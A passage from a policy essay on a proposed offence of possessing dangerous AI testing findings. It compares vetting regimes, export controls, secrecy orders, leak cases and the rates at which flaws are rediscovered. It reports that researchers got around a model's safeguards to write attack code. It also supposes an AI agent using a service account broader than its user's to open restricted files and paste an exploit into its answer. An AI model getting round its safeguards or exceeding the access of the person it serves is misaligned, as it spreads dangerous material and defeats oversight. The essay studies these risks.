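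The acquittal supports one argument for a possession rule. Prosecutors had evidence of a year of uploads, two Chinese companies and a false alibi, but still could not prove whom Ding meant to help when he copied the files. He applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after the copying had ended. Under an offence of knowingly keeping the files, prosecutors would not have had to prove whom he meant to help. But he was convicted of theft without such an offence, and received roughly half the maximum sentence in the model clause. The new offence would therefore add little for staff who take files to start a business.

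### An employer can authorise anyone

The gap appears when the holder has no commercial purpose or the employer does not object. Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection does not depend on whether the information is dangerous.

A court might find that a protocol for a biological weapon, produced during a safety test, isn't a trade secret, because the developer has no product to make from it and competitors would gain little by having it. Even if it is a trade secret, prosecutors would struggle to prove that a member of staff who copied it to give to an extremist group intended an economic benefit, because she would be acting out of ideology. Prosecutors would have to rely on terrorism or weapons laws, which usually require proof of her purpose.

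The owner's consent is also a complete defence to a charge of stealing a secret. A developer could give an elicitation method to an investor, a favoured customer or every new recruit, and none of them would commit an offence by holding it. It could also publish the method, which would permanently end the protection. These rules are sensible for a recipe or a chip design, where a careless owner mostly harms itself. But if an exploit leaks and is used to break into a hospital's network, the loss falls on the hospital, which had no part in deciding who received the exploit.

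The model clause makes anyone with written permission from a developer an authorised holder. If the permission needs no justification, the clause protects little more than the developer's control over its files. A legislature could require the developer to show that each person needs the record for a task and has passed some check, but it would then have to decide what that check should be.

### Clearances, safeguards information and insider lists

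A security clearance is the most demanding option. Government investigators examine the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, and an official decides whether to trust her with classified information. At the end of 2024, top secret cases for American contractors took about eight months on average, and secret cases took four to five. Some applicants can start work earlier with an interim clearance.

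The United States gives security clearances only to its citizens. An agency can grant limited access to a foreigner with rare skills, but that access goes no higher than secret and excludes Restricted Data. The employer also needs its own clearance, for which the government must review its foreign ownership and have a reason for it to see classified material. Most findings at developers are not classified, so a company that wanted to clear its testers might find no agency willing to sponsor it. The RAND proposal to open up vetting programmes would help, perhaps without requiring the full clearance system.

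Nuclear power offers a less demanding model. Safeguards information is unclassified material that would help someone attack or steal from a nuclear site, such as guards' routes or the layout of alarms. Congress introduced controls on it in 1980. A person who wants to see it needs a task that requires it, an FBI fingerprint check, and a finding that she is trustworthy and reliable, based on her employment, education and references. The rules do not require her to have a clearance or be a citizen. The site's operator can make the decision itself.

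This is a close match for findings, since private staff hold privately created information that could endanger the public. The duty also arises from possession, so anyone who produces, receives or acquires safeguards information must protect it from unauthorised disclosure, and a wilful violation can be a crime. One weakness is that the company judges its own staff, and a developer in a hurry to release a model would have a reason to approve everybody. A background check also covers only past conduct, and the check Google might have run on Ding in 2019 would have come three years before he uploaded anything.

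The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company with traded securities to draw up an insider list of everyone who works for it and has access to inside information, including outside advisers. The list gives the reason for each person's access and the date and time it began. The company must keep the list for at least five years, send it to the regulator on request, and take reasonable steps to get each person on it to acknowledge their legal duties in writing. Listing involves no vetting, so it does not keep a spy out. However, an investigator could start from the list, and the written acknowledgement would help to prove that a member of staff knew the rules.

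| | Security clearance | Safeguards information | Insider list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government official | The company, under a regulator's rules | The company |
| Check on the person | Full government investigation | Fingerprints, work history, education, references | None |
| Citizenship | Citizens, with rare exceptions | No requirement | No requirement |
| Main weakness for AI findings | Slow, and excludes many researchers | The company has an interest in approving people | Records access without limiting it |

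### Foreign staff and deemed exports

A rule limited to citizens would exclude a large part of the workforce, because so many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. Figures for individual developers are scarce, but the think tank MacroPolo looked at where researchers with papers at a leading 2022 conference had taken their first degrees. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, about 38% had taken them in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these people will since have become permanent residents or citizens.

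American export law already treats staff differently depending on their citizenship and residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An employer may therefore need a licence for this "deemed export" before a foreign employee can read a controlled file. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

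This line would have missed both men in the cases above, because Ding had become a permanent resident the year before he started copying, and Mint reports that Alfozan is one too. A citizens-only clearance would have excluded them, along with thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. One conviction and one accusation are far too few to show which nationalities carry more risk. The advocacy group Humans First has nonetheless used such cases to argue that foreign staff at AI companies are a security threat. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue instead for vetting based on the risk each role and person presents, so that American companies can keep recruiting abroad.

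A release must also actually reveal technology. The Commerce Department's export bureau explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough, so a foreign engineer who could search a log but never does would not have received an export.

### The suspension of June 2026

The government first used these powers on an AI model on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed and was available to fewer customers.

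The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two authorities. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

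The letter covered staff as well as customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the letter barred "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer. It could have separated its employees more easily, because a firm knows its employees' nationalities, but the statement does not explain how Anthropic handled access inside the company.

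A second letter on 26 June exempted foreign staff at Anthropic and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he reserved the right to reimpose them and gave no criteria for doing so.

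A dangerous capability finding prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and write code that demonstrated attacks. The government regarded this as a serious threat. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any workaround. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 security executives signed a letter calling the danger overstated, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable.

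The order's legal basis is stronger for staff than for customers in one respect, because an engineer who works directly with the weights receives the technology, as both the Harvard essay and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) accept. A customer sends a question to a server and gets an answer without receiving the model, and Mayer Brown lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. But the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, and it is hard to see how it justified a ban on a Canadian employee in San Francisco. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

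Rozenshtein's practical objection seems just as important. A control on weights could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the longer term, it would make foreign recruits harder to attract.

The letter controlled two models and did not mention findings from them. A foreign tester who had saved an exploit on 11 June could apparently keep it the following week, although she could no longer run the model that produced it. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs might count as controlled technology in their own right, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item such as software for cyberattacks. That would bring deemed-export law much closer to the draft definition's category of hazardous output. But the law would still regulate only what the developer releases to foreigners, so a citizen with the same exploit on her laptop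 would be unaffected.

### The numbers in the invented case

In the hypothetical case, 1,500 of the developer's 4,000 staff can search the test logs, and 12 outside evaluators hold extracts. Suppose the developer moves the exploits and prompts into a separate store and asks each team who needs them. The teams name 120 people, including the 30 who know the elicitation method. The other 1,380 lose access to those files whichever system the legislature chooses, but can still search the rest of the logs.

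That leaves 132 people, including the evaluators. Assume that 80 are American citizens, 20 are permanent residents and 32 are neither. Of the 30 who know the method, 15 are citizens, 6 are permanent residents and 9 are neither. Assume also that a top secret clearance takes eight months, that the company can complete safeguards-style checks in four weeks, and that three people fail them. These numbers are invented, except for the eight months.

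| System | Authorised, of 132 | Time needed | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | 80 at most | Eight months, once the company itself has a clearance | 52 non-citizens, including 15 of the 30 who know the method |
| Safeguards-style check | 129 | Four weeks | Three people who fail |
| Insider list | 132 | A few days | Nobody |
| Deemed-export control | 100 | Immediate; others wait for licences | 32 foreign nationals, including 9 of the 30 |

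Under a clearance requirement, the developer would lose 15 of its most knowledgeable testers, half the group, and those 15 would still remember the method. Without a transition period, the other half would be idle for most of a year. An evaluator who gets less than a week with a model before its release cannot wait eight months for permission to see the results.

The safeguards-style check seems the best fit for most findings. It excludes people for a reason connected to their own conduct, and it is quick enough to use for a new project. An insider list would complement it well, because the developer has to record access anyway and keeping the list takes little extra work once the files are in a separate store. The regulator could audit a sample of the company's decisions to limit the risk that the company approves everyone. Full clearances make more sense for a handful of people who handle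 complete weapon protocols or compare findings with secret intelligence.

The choice also depends on which threat most concerns the legislature. If it is foreign intelligence services, checking fingerprints and references offers little protection, because a capable service will recruit someone with a clean record. Clearance investigators look harder at foreign ties and debts, but they have also approved people who turned out to be spies, so clearance reduces the risk without eliminating it.

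### People who already hold findings

When the rule takes effect, the 132 people will already have controlled files, and nobody will have checked them yet. The American Constitution and the European Convention both forbid a legislature to punish them for holding the files before then. It can punish them for keeping the files afterwards, but it would be foolish to start on the first day.

A fair transition would treat everyone who currently needs the findings for work as an authorised holder for, say, three months, while the company completes its checks. Holders without such a need would get a notice, and the model clause's seven days would start when they read it. American officials used a similar arrangement when they banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court later struck down the ban for a reason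 unrelated to the 90-day period.

Former staff are harder to reach. Suppose the developer's download records show that 45 former staff saved extracts from the logs. The developer writes to all of them, and 38 confirm that they have deleted their copies. The other seven may have moved or ignored the letter. Under the model clause, none of the seven commits an offence unless prosecutors can prove that they read a notice. This protects people who have forgotten an old hard drive, but it also leaves some copies undeleted. The developer can reduce the problem by asking staff to certify, before they leave, what they have kept.

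### Staff who change employer

If one of the 30 resigns and joins a rival developer, her authority to hold the logs should end when she leaves, because she no longer has a task that requires them. If she keeps a copy, she has broken her contract and may have committed both trade secret theft and the possession offence.

The rule is harder to apply to what a departing employee remembers. The model clause does not cover memory, and it should not stop her from changing jobs. Federal trade secret law similarly prohibits courts from barring someone from a new job merely because of what she knows. California goes further and generally refuses to enforce agreements that forbid staff to work for a competitor.

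At the new company, a manager asks her to test whether its model can break into networks, and she types her old method into a file. She now needs the record for her work, so on a loose reading of the model clause she is an authorised holder, although her former employer never agreed to it. This may be good for public safety, because the rival will learn about a danger in its own model before an attacker does, but to the former employer it looks like theft.

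If a researcher moves to another developer and her old employer objects to her using a testing method she learned there, the possession rule should leave the dispute to trade secret law. If her authority to hold the method depended on the old employer's permission, that employer could use a criminal statute to keep the method from competitors. But she should not have to risk a lawsuit to make a model safer. A regulator that already holds reports of the method could pass it to other developers whose models might respond to it, so that the source of their knowledge is clear. Her new employer would then apply its own checks to whoever received the method.

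### Outside evaluators

If the developer alone can authorise the 12 evaluators, it can also withdraw that authority. It might write to an evaluator who planned to criticise the model, ending her permission and giving her seven days to delete her evidence. Under the reporting clause, she could keep the evidence she needed to report a danger, but not the evidence she needed to answer the company's objections to a published criticism.

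It would be safer for the regulator to authorise evaluators itself, for a fixed period that continues after the contract ends. The evaluating firm could run the same staff checks as a developer. The regulator could withdraw the authorisation early for a security failure, but not because the developer disliked the results.

Nationality rules are a particular problem because they can shut out allied evaluators. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside American officials in the weeks before launch. The letter of 12 June covered foreign nationals everywhere and mentioned no exception for allied governments, so on its face it would have cut off the British testers. A rule for findings should let officials recognise equivalent checks by a trusted foreign government. Otherwise, a British evaluator who found an unknown danger in an American model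 might be unable to keep the proof.

The Amazon researchers raise another problem because they worked for an investor and supplier that also used the model, not for the developer or a testing firm. Once they had a working technique, Anthropic needed it to repair the safeguards, the government needed it to judge the threat, and other developers perhaps needed it to test their own models. A rule that let the researchers send the technique to officials but not to Anthropic would slow the repair. It should therefore always be lawful to disclose such a technique to the developer of the affected model through a secure channel.

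### Searchable logs

Until the developer separates its files, 1,500 people can access the exploits, and existing laws differ on how many of them would be covered. An insider list includes everyone with access, so all 1,500 would be on it. Deemed-export rules depend on what a person actually received, so they would not cover most of the 1,500. The model clause would not apply to staff who have never opened the exploits.

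Accidental search results are a harder case. An engineer searching for an error message might find 40 lines of working attack code on the results page. She recognises it and closes the page, but her browser may have kept a copy without her meaning to save one. The model clause gives her seven days from reading a notice, and a results page is unlikely to display one. A sensible system would let her report the result with one click, delete the copy automatically and record that she acted properly.

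The developer bears the larger responsibility because it can set permissions once for everybody. It would be unjust to prosecute one of the 1,500 for finding what the company had left in a shared store. The law could instead require developers to store controlled files separately and record each time someone opens one. These records would also protect staff, because an engineer accused of holding the method could use them to show that she had never read it.

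### AI agents

An AI agent searching the logs can copy an exploit into a summary, a temporary file or a message to another agent. Often nobody would be guilty under the model clause for the copying, so the agent's permissions matter more than the clause does.

Suppose an engineer outside the 120 asks an agent to explain why last night's tests crashed. The agent runs under a service account with wider permissions than hers. It opens the separate store, traces the crashes to an exploit there and pastes the exploit into its answer. She asked an ordinary question, and the controls on her own account worked. The fault was giving the agent access she did not have.

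Companies faced a similar problem in June, when Greenberg Traurig warned that a limit on foreign nationals also applied to indirect use, so customers had to consider internal tools and autonomous agents that passed requests to the suspended models. An agent should likewise have no more access to findings than the person it is working for or, if several people share it, the least trusted of them. This will make some agents less useful, but the developer could keep a separate agent for the 120 people who have passed the checks.

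Deleting the agent's copies mostly requires good records. The agent's working files need an expiry date, and someone on the security team should be able to find every place where it wrote a controlled passage. Training is harder to undo. If the developer trains its next model on its test logs, that model may reproduce the method for anyone who asks in the right way, including staff who have never had access to the store. No employee would be keeping a record, and the weights contain no file that a reviewer could mark or remove. The developer should therefore have to exclude controlled findings from training data, unless it is training a model specifically to recognise or refuse them and restricts access to that model as it does to the logs.

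## Enforcing the rule, and how long findings stay secret

A possession offence deters people only if investigators can discover and prove a breach. Even then, enforcement may not be worth the effort if outsiders soon make the same findings.

### How breaches come to light

American prosecutors charge few people over secret documents. Federal agencies referred 120 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department in 2017 and 88 in 2018, but only a handful of people faced charges in those years. These figures cover disclosure, not retention. An agency can count a leak once a newspaper prints it, but it has no similar way to notice an employee who secretly keeps a document, so nobody knows how much retention goes undetected.

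Britain makes more use of its possession offence for terrorist information, Section 58, which regularly ranks among the most common charges in the Home Office's terrorism statistics. Police often find the files on a phone or computer seized for another reason, so the number of cases depends partly on how many devices they search. Prosecutions under the entire Computer Misuse Act, which includes the offence on hacking tools, usually number in the dozens a year.

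American cases tend to begin when secret material appears in public. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents to a chat group on Discord. In April 2023 investigators identified him from Discord's account records and from government logs of what he had opened. He pleaded guilty to six counts of keeping and passing on defence information and received a 15-year sentence. In 2017, after a secret report reached a news site, an audit showed that six people had printed it. Only one of them, Reality Winner, had used her work computer to email the site. In both cases the logs were useful because investigators already knew which documents to look for.

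### Twenty years of copying

Harold Martin took secret files home for nearly 20 years before the government noticed. He worked for a series of contractors with access to American intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

On 13 August 2016 a Twitter account linked to Martin sent cryptic messages to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Half an hour later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA hacking tools. Politico reported in 2019 that Kaspersky's staff worked out who owned the account and told the NSA. Two weeks after the messages, FBI agents searched Martin's house, shed and car in Maryland and took thousands of pages and up to 50 terabytes of data, some of it highly classified.

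Investigators first suspected Martin of supplying the Shadow Brokers, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on. They charged him with 20 counts of wilfully keeping defence information. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. He pleaded guilty to one count in March 2019, and that July a judge sentenced him to nine years.

The retention offence let prosecutors punish Martin and recover the files without proving that he meant any harm, which is what supporters of a possession rule want. But this came very late, after years in which a spy could have broken into the shed and taken whatever was there. The NSA had stricter controls than most companies could tolerate, and it still learned about Martin from outside the agency.

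### Leaks from developers

A possession offence could not sensibly punish anyone involved in some recent leaks from developers. In March 2026, about two weeks before the official announcement of Claude Mythos, *Fortune* reported that a configuration error at Anthropic had left a draft of the announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The draft included a warning about the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic closed the store. The journalists had read a public file, and the model clause would not have applied either because the draft gave only the headline result.

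Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The code included references to unreleased models. Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub at first took down thousands of projects in response, many of which Anthropic had not meant to target, and copies of the code kept circulating.

Staff accused of taking information have faced legal action. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI, and had renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. A federal judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room faces a criminal case. Going by public accounts, none of these incidents involved an elicitation method or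 a working exploit, so they are weak evidence of how often the most dangerous material leaks, especially since a company has little reason to announce such a leak.

### Copied files and remembered facts

When an engineer downloads an exploit, the server records her account, the file and the time. Her laptop records when the copy arrived and perhaps when she last opened it, and a backup service may keep a copy after she deletes hers. An investigator who finds the file can compare its hash with the original's. The developer can also vary the wording slightly in each reader's copy, for example, so that a leaked copy identifies the person who received it.

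A careful person can avoid much of this. If she photographs her screen, the server records only that she opened a file she needed for work. Retyping the text defeats the hash check and may remove the small changes. But the photograph or the retyped page is still a record, and police can find it in a search.

Passing on a remembered fact leaves no such trace. If one of the 30 people who know the elicitation method explains it to a friend over dinner, the main evidence is what the two of them are willing to say. A prosecutor might point out that the friend's company began using the method a week later. The friend could answer that his own team discovered it, which becomes easier to believe as more teams test strong models. Independent discovery therefore makes a leak harder to prove, in addition to making the secret less valuable.

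### Invention secrecy orders

The United States has long used its patent system to impose secrecy on private ideas. An inventor who applies for a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent staff screen applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects and send likely matches to defence agencies. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the last readable version of the list, from 1971, included inflatable boats.

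If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, as it confirmed in the Federal Register (2025). The order delays the patent and bars the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention from disclosing it. Breaking the order can lead to a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The inventor can ask the government to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but she may not know why officials chose her application. She can keep her own notes, because the order restricts disclosure.

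The number of secrecy orders in force has been rising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 5,915 at the end of fiscal 2020 and 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 45 new orders in 2020 and 356 in 2024. Most cover inventions that the government owns or paid for. Private inventors with no such connection received 76 new orders over the five years, and none in 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents, gives 6,543 orders in force for fiscal 2025, with 18 on private inventors.

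A secrecy order lasts a year in peacetime, but agencies can renew it indefinitely. The Patent Office lifted only 40 in 2024, less than 1% of those in force at the start of the year. Some of the inventions may well still be dangerous. But the House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that six of the NSA's seven remaining orders covered code-related inventions more than 40 years old. The Air Force declassified its radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on their patent application lasted until 1975.

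Inventors have had little success in challenging secrecy orders or getting compensated for them. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and officials had rejected ten.

### The order against George Davida

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a device for encrypting messages. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the university applied for a patent through an affiliated foundation in October 1977. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he explained the invention's principles to anyone except federal agents. The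 letter did not explain why the order was imposed, how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

The order caused an uproar, and the government withdrew it in June 1978. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the journal *Science* that the order had been a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had approved it even though the material had already appeared in print.

A second order that spring covered a voice scrambler designed by Carl Nicolai and others in Seattle. This time senior NSA staff reviewed the application and disagreed. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes one official, Howard Rosenblum, who thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. Inman approved the order anyway because he believed officials should err on the side of national security when uncertain. The government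 lifted the order in October.

Inman's new rule requires a board of the agency's most senior staff to agree to each order. The same requirement would suit the draft definition's 30-day confirmation of elicitation methods. Nicolai's case suggests that expert review is not enough if officials settle every doubt in favour of secrecy. Officials should have to search for published equivalents before they confirm a method, and lift the control if they find one.

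The NSA then asked researchers to submit cryptography papers for voluntary review. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and both disputes ended to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein warns against expecting the same result elsewhere. Only a few dozen people worked on public cryptography, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI testing involves far more people, many of them at competing companies.

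### What wartime secrecy achieved

The Patent Office issued enough secrecy orders during the Second World War for economists to measure their effects. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the total at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share reached one in three or four. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives.

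The government lifted almost all the orders on 30 November 1945, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. A patent application from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to study the effect of longer secrecy. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so he compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and looked at how the gap changed between early and late applications. He also checked the results against about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but left open.

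Gross tested whether the orders had kept inventions out of view by taking 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles and tracking them in later patents and scanned books. Nearly 100 came from secret patents. Use of these stems followed the same path as use of the others until 1945, then jumped. This is good evidence that the orders kept technical ideas out of print, though other wartime controls probably helped, and it cannot show what foreign spies had learned.

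The harm from secrecy appeared in later research. Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so longer secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without suppressing the ideas permanently. Firms with a high share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms.

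Gross also found that secrecy hindered commercialization. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, whereas its catalogues included about a tenth of comparable terms from open patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The study's evidence is incomplete, because American patents listed citations only from 1947 and a firm that stopped patenting may have continued inventing in private. The research office's contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, particularly with military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of citations to their work. These contractors differed from other firms in many ways, so permission may not fully explain the result. Still, the comparison supports giving other developers and software maintainers a quick way to get access to secret findings.

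### How soon others find the same flaw

The wartime orders could delay follow-on research for years partly because other inventors did not quickly produce the same inventions. The chance that someone else finds the same software flaw is called the rediscovery rate.

In 2017 researchers at RAND studied about 200 exploits for privately held flaws and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 flaws reported to software makers and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. If those rates stayed constant, outsiders would find half of a stockpile in about 12 years at the RAND rate, but in three or four years at the higher rates.

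The two samples were very different. RAND's exploits came from people who specialised in finding and hiding obscure flaws, while Herr and his co-authors studied popular products such as Google's Chrome browser, where many people were looking for flaws. Both estimates predate AI models that can search code by themselves. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, still cite the 5.7% figure when they explain the usual practice of giving a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That practice assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

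*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily cheap models could find flaws that an AI system had already discovered. It gave ten models the vulnerable code for 95 public flaws in eight software projects and pointed them to the relevant files. A separate model counted a report as a success only if it identified the same fault, attack and effect. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts. Three cheap models sharing twelve attempts found 70 for $66.

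These results understate how hard rediscovery would be in practice, because an attacker normally has to work out which files to examine. The flaws were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. AISLE, the company behind the study, sells security analysis and had found the original flaws. When the models had a generated briefing on the code, they also produced about four separate findings for every flaw they rediscovered, and someone would have to sort through the rest.

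The best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript, a language used mainly for web applications, but only 28 of the 45 in C, which is used for much of the internet's basic software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on C flaws that public patches linked to Claude Mythos. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but a finding in old, heavily checked C code may stay exclusive much longer than one in a web application.

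Lbath and colleagues compared more than 300,000 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws with the timelines of about 1,400 disclosures. In 2026 the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled, and people reported several times as many severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more. Yet the time from report to fix, and from disclosure to attack, had not changed noticeably. The paper is a preprint, and these records do not measure rediscovery directly, but they make it risky to assume that an old flaw will stay hidden just because nobody found it for ten years.

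### The gap between open and closed models

Keeping a finding about an unreleased model secret is much less useful once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has the same capability. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months.

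Estimates of this gap mostly describe general ability, so they don't measure how long a particular finding will stay secret. An open model might match last spring's leader at mathematics and coding but still be worse at finding flaws in C code. Lbath and colleagues looked at security work specifically and found that open-weight models caught up with the most autonomous systems within months at finding flaws and proving they were real. They also found that by October 2025, AI agents had found, proved and patched flaws without human help. That was six months before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so part of what made Mythos alarming was already possible elsewhere.

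A finding can also stop being exclusive well before an open model catches up. A rival developer may already have the same result and be keeping it quiet, or someone may reach it by combining an older model with better tools. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) described this second route when models were much weaker. But an elicitation method that took months of skilled work could stay secret even after an open model is strong enough for it to work, because nobody outside has thought of trying it. The time an open model takes to catch up is therefore only a rough guide to when others could find something, and a poor guide for a particular flaw or method.

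### Secrecy gained and defence delayed

Secrecy can slow down the people it is meant to protect. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of a British report on whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Quist thinks this and the physicist Gregory Breit's secretiveness about neutron research probably delayed the American bomb significantly.

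We can make the same comparison for the hypothetical developer whose model breaks into corporate networks. A possession rule can postpone a leak, but it cannot stop others from making the same discovery, so the secrecy it gains ends when they do. The table gives invented dates, in months after the developer's discovery. The delay is the extra time defenders wait because of the rule.

| Layer | Leak without the rule | Leak with the rule | Others find it | Secrecy gained | Delay to defenders |
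|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Elicitation method | Month 5 | Month 10 | Month 8 | 3 months | 1 month, for staff checks at other developers |
| Exploit for one product | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 7 | 5 months | None if the product's maintainers have authority in advance; 1 month if they need checks |

Keeping a headline result secret delays attackers and defenders by the same amount of time, because both learn it from the same sentence. But companies that hear the result in month 2 can begin tightening their networks while attackers still have no method. This supports leaving headline results out of the rule.

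The method is a closer case. The rule would keep it from leaking until month 10, but others work it out in month 8, so the last two months gain nothing. A one-month delay seems reasonable for three months of secrecy, provided other developers can get the method after passing the checks. If they had to discover it themselves, they might spend eight months selling models that nobody had tested for the same weakness. Three months may also be an overestimate, since the model clause does not stop any of the 30 from passing on what they remember.

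The rule helps most in the case of the exploit. Suppose the maintainers need three months to write a patch. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months after its release to reach 90% of a company's machines, so assume that users are reasonably safe by month 9. Without the rule, attackers have the exploit from month 2, and users are exposed for seven months. With the rule, users are exposed for only two months, starting in month 7, when someone else finds the flaw. If the maintainers must wait a month for checks before starting on the patch, it arrives a month later and users are exposed for three months.

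If a cheap model finds the flaw in month 3 and maintainers have been authorised in advance, the rule reduces users' exposure from seven months to six. A one-month check would cancel that benefit. The faster others can find a flaw, the more it matters to get the report to the people who can fix it, and the less a prosecution for holding the file can achieve.

An official could renew each designation every three months, but only after asking whether anyone else has published the method or found an equivalent. If nobody replies, the control should end automatically, unlike under the annual renewal of secrecy orders. The official would sometimes release a method that no outsider knew, and a foreign intelligence service that had secretly found a method would not say so. But the 30 people who know the method could at least test in an afternoon which public models now respond to it and tell the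 official.
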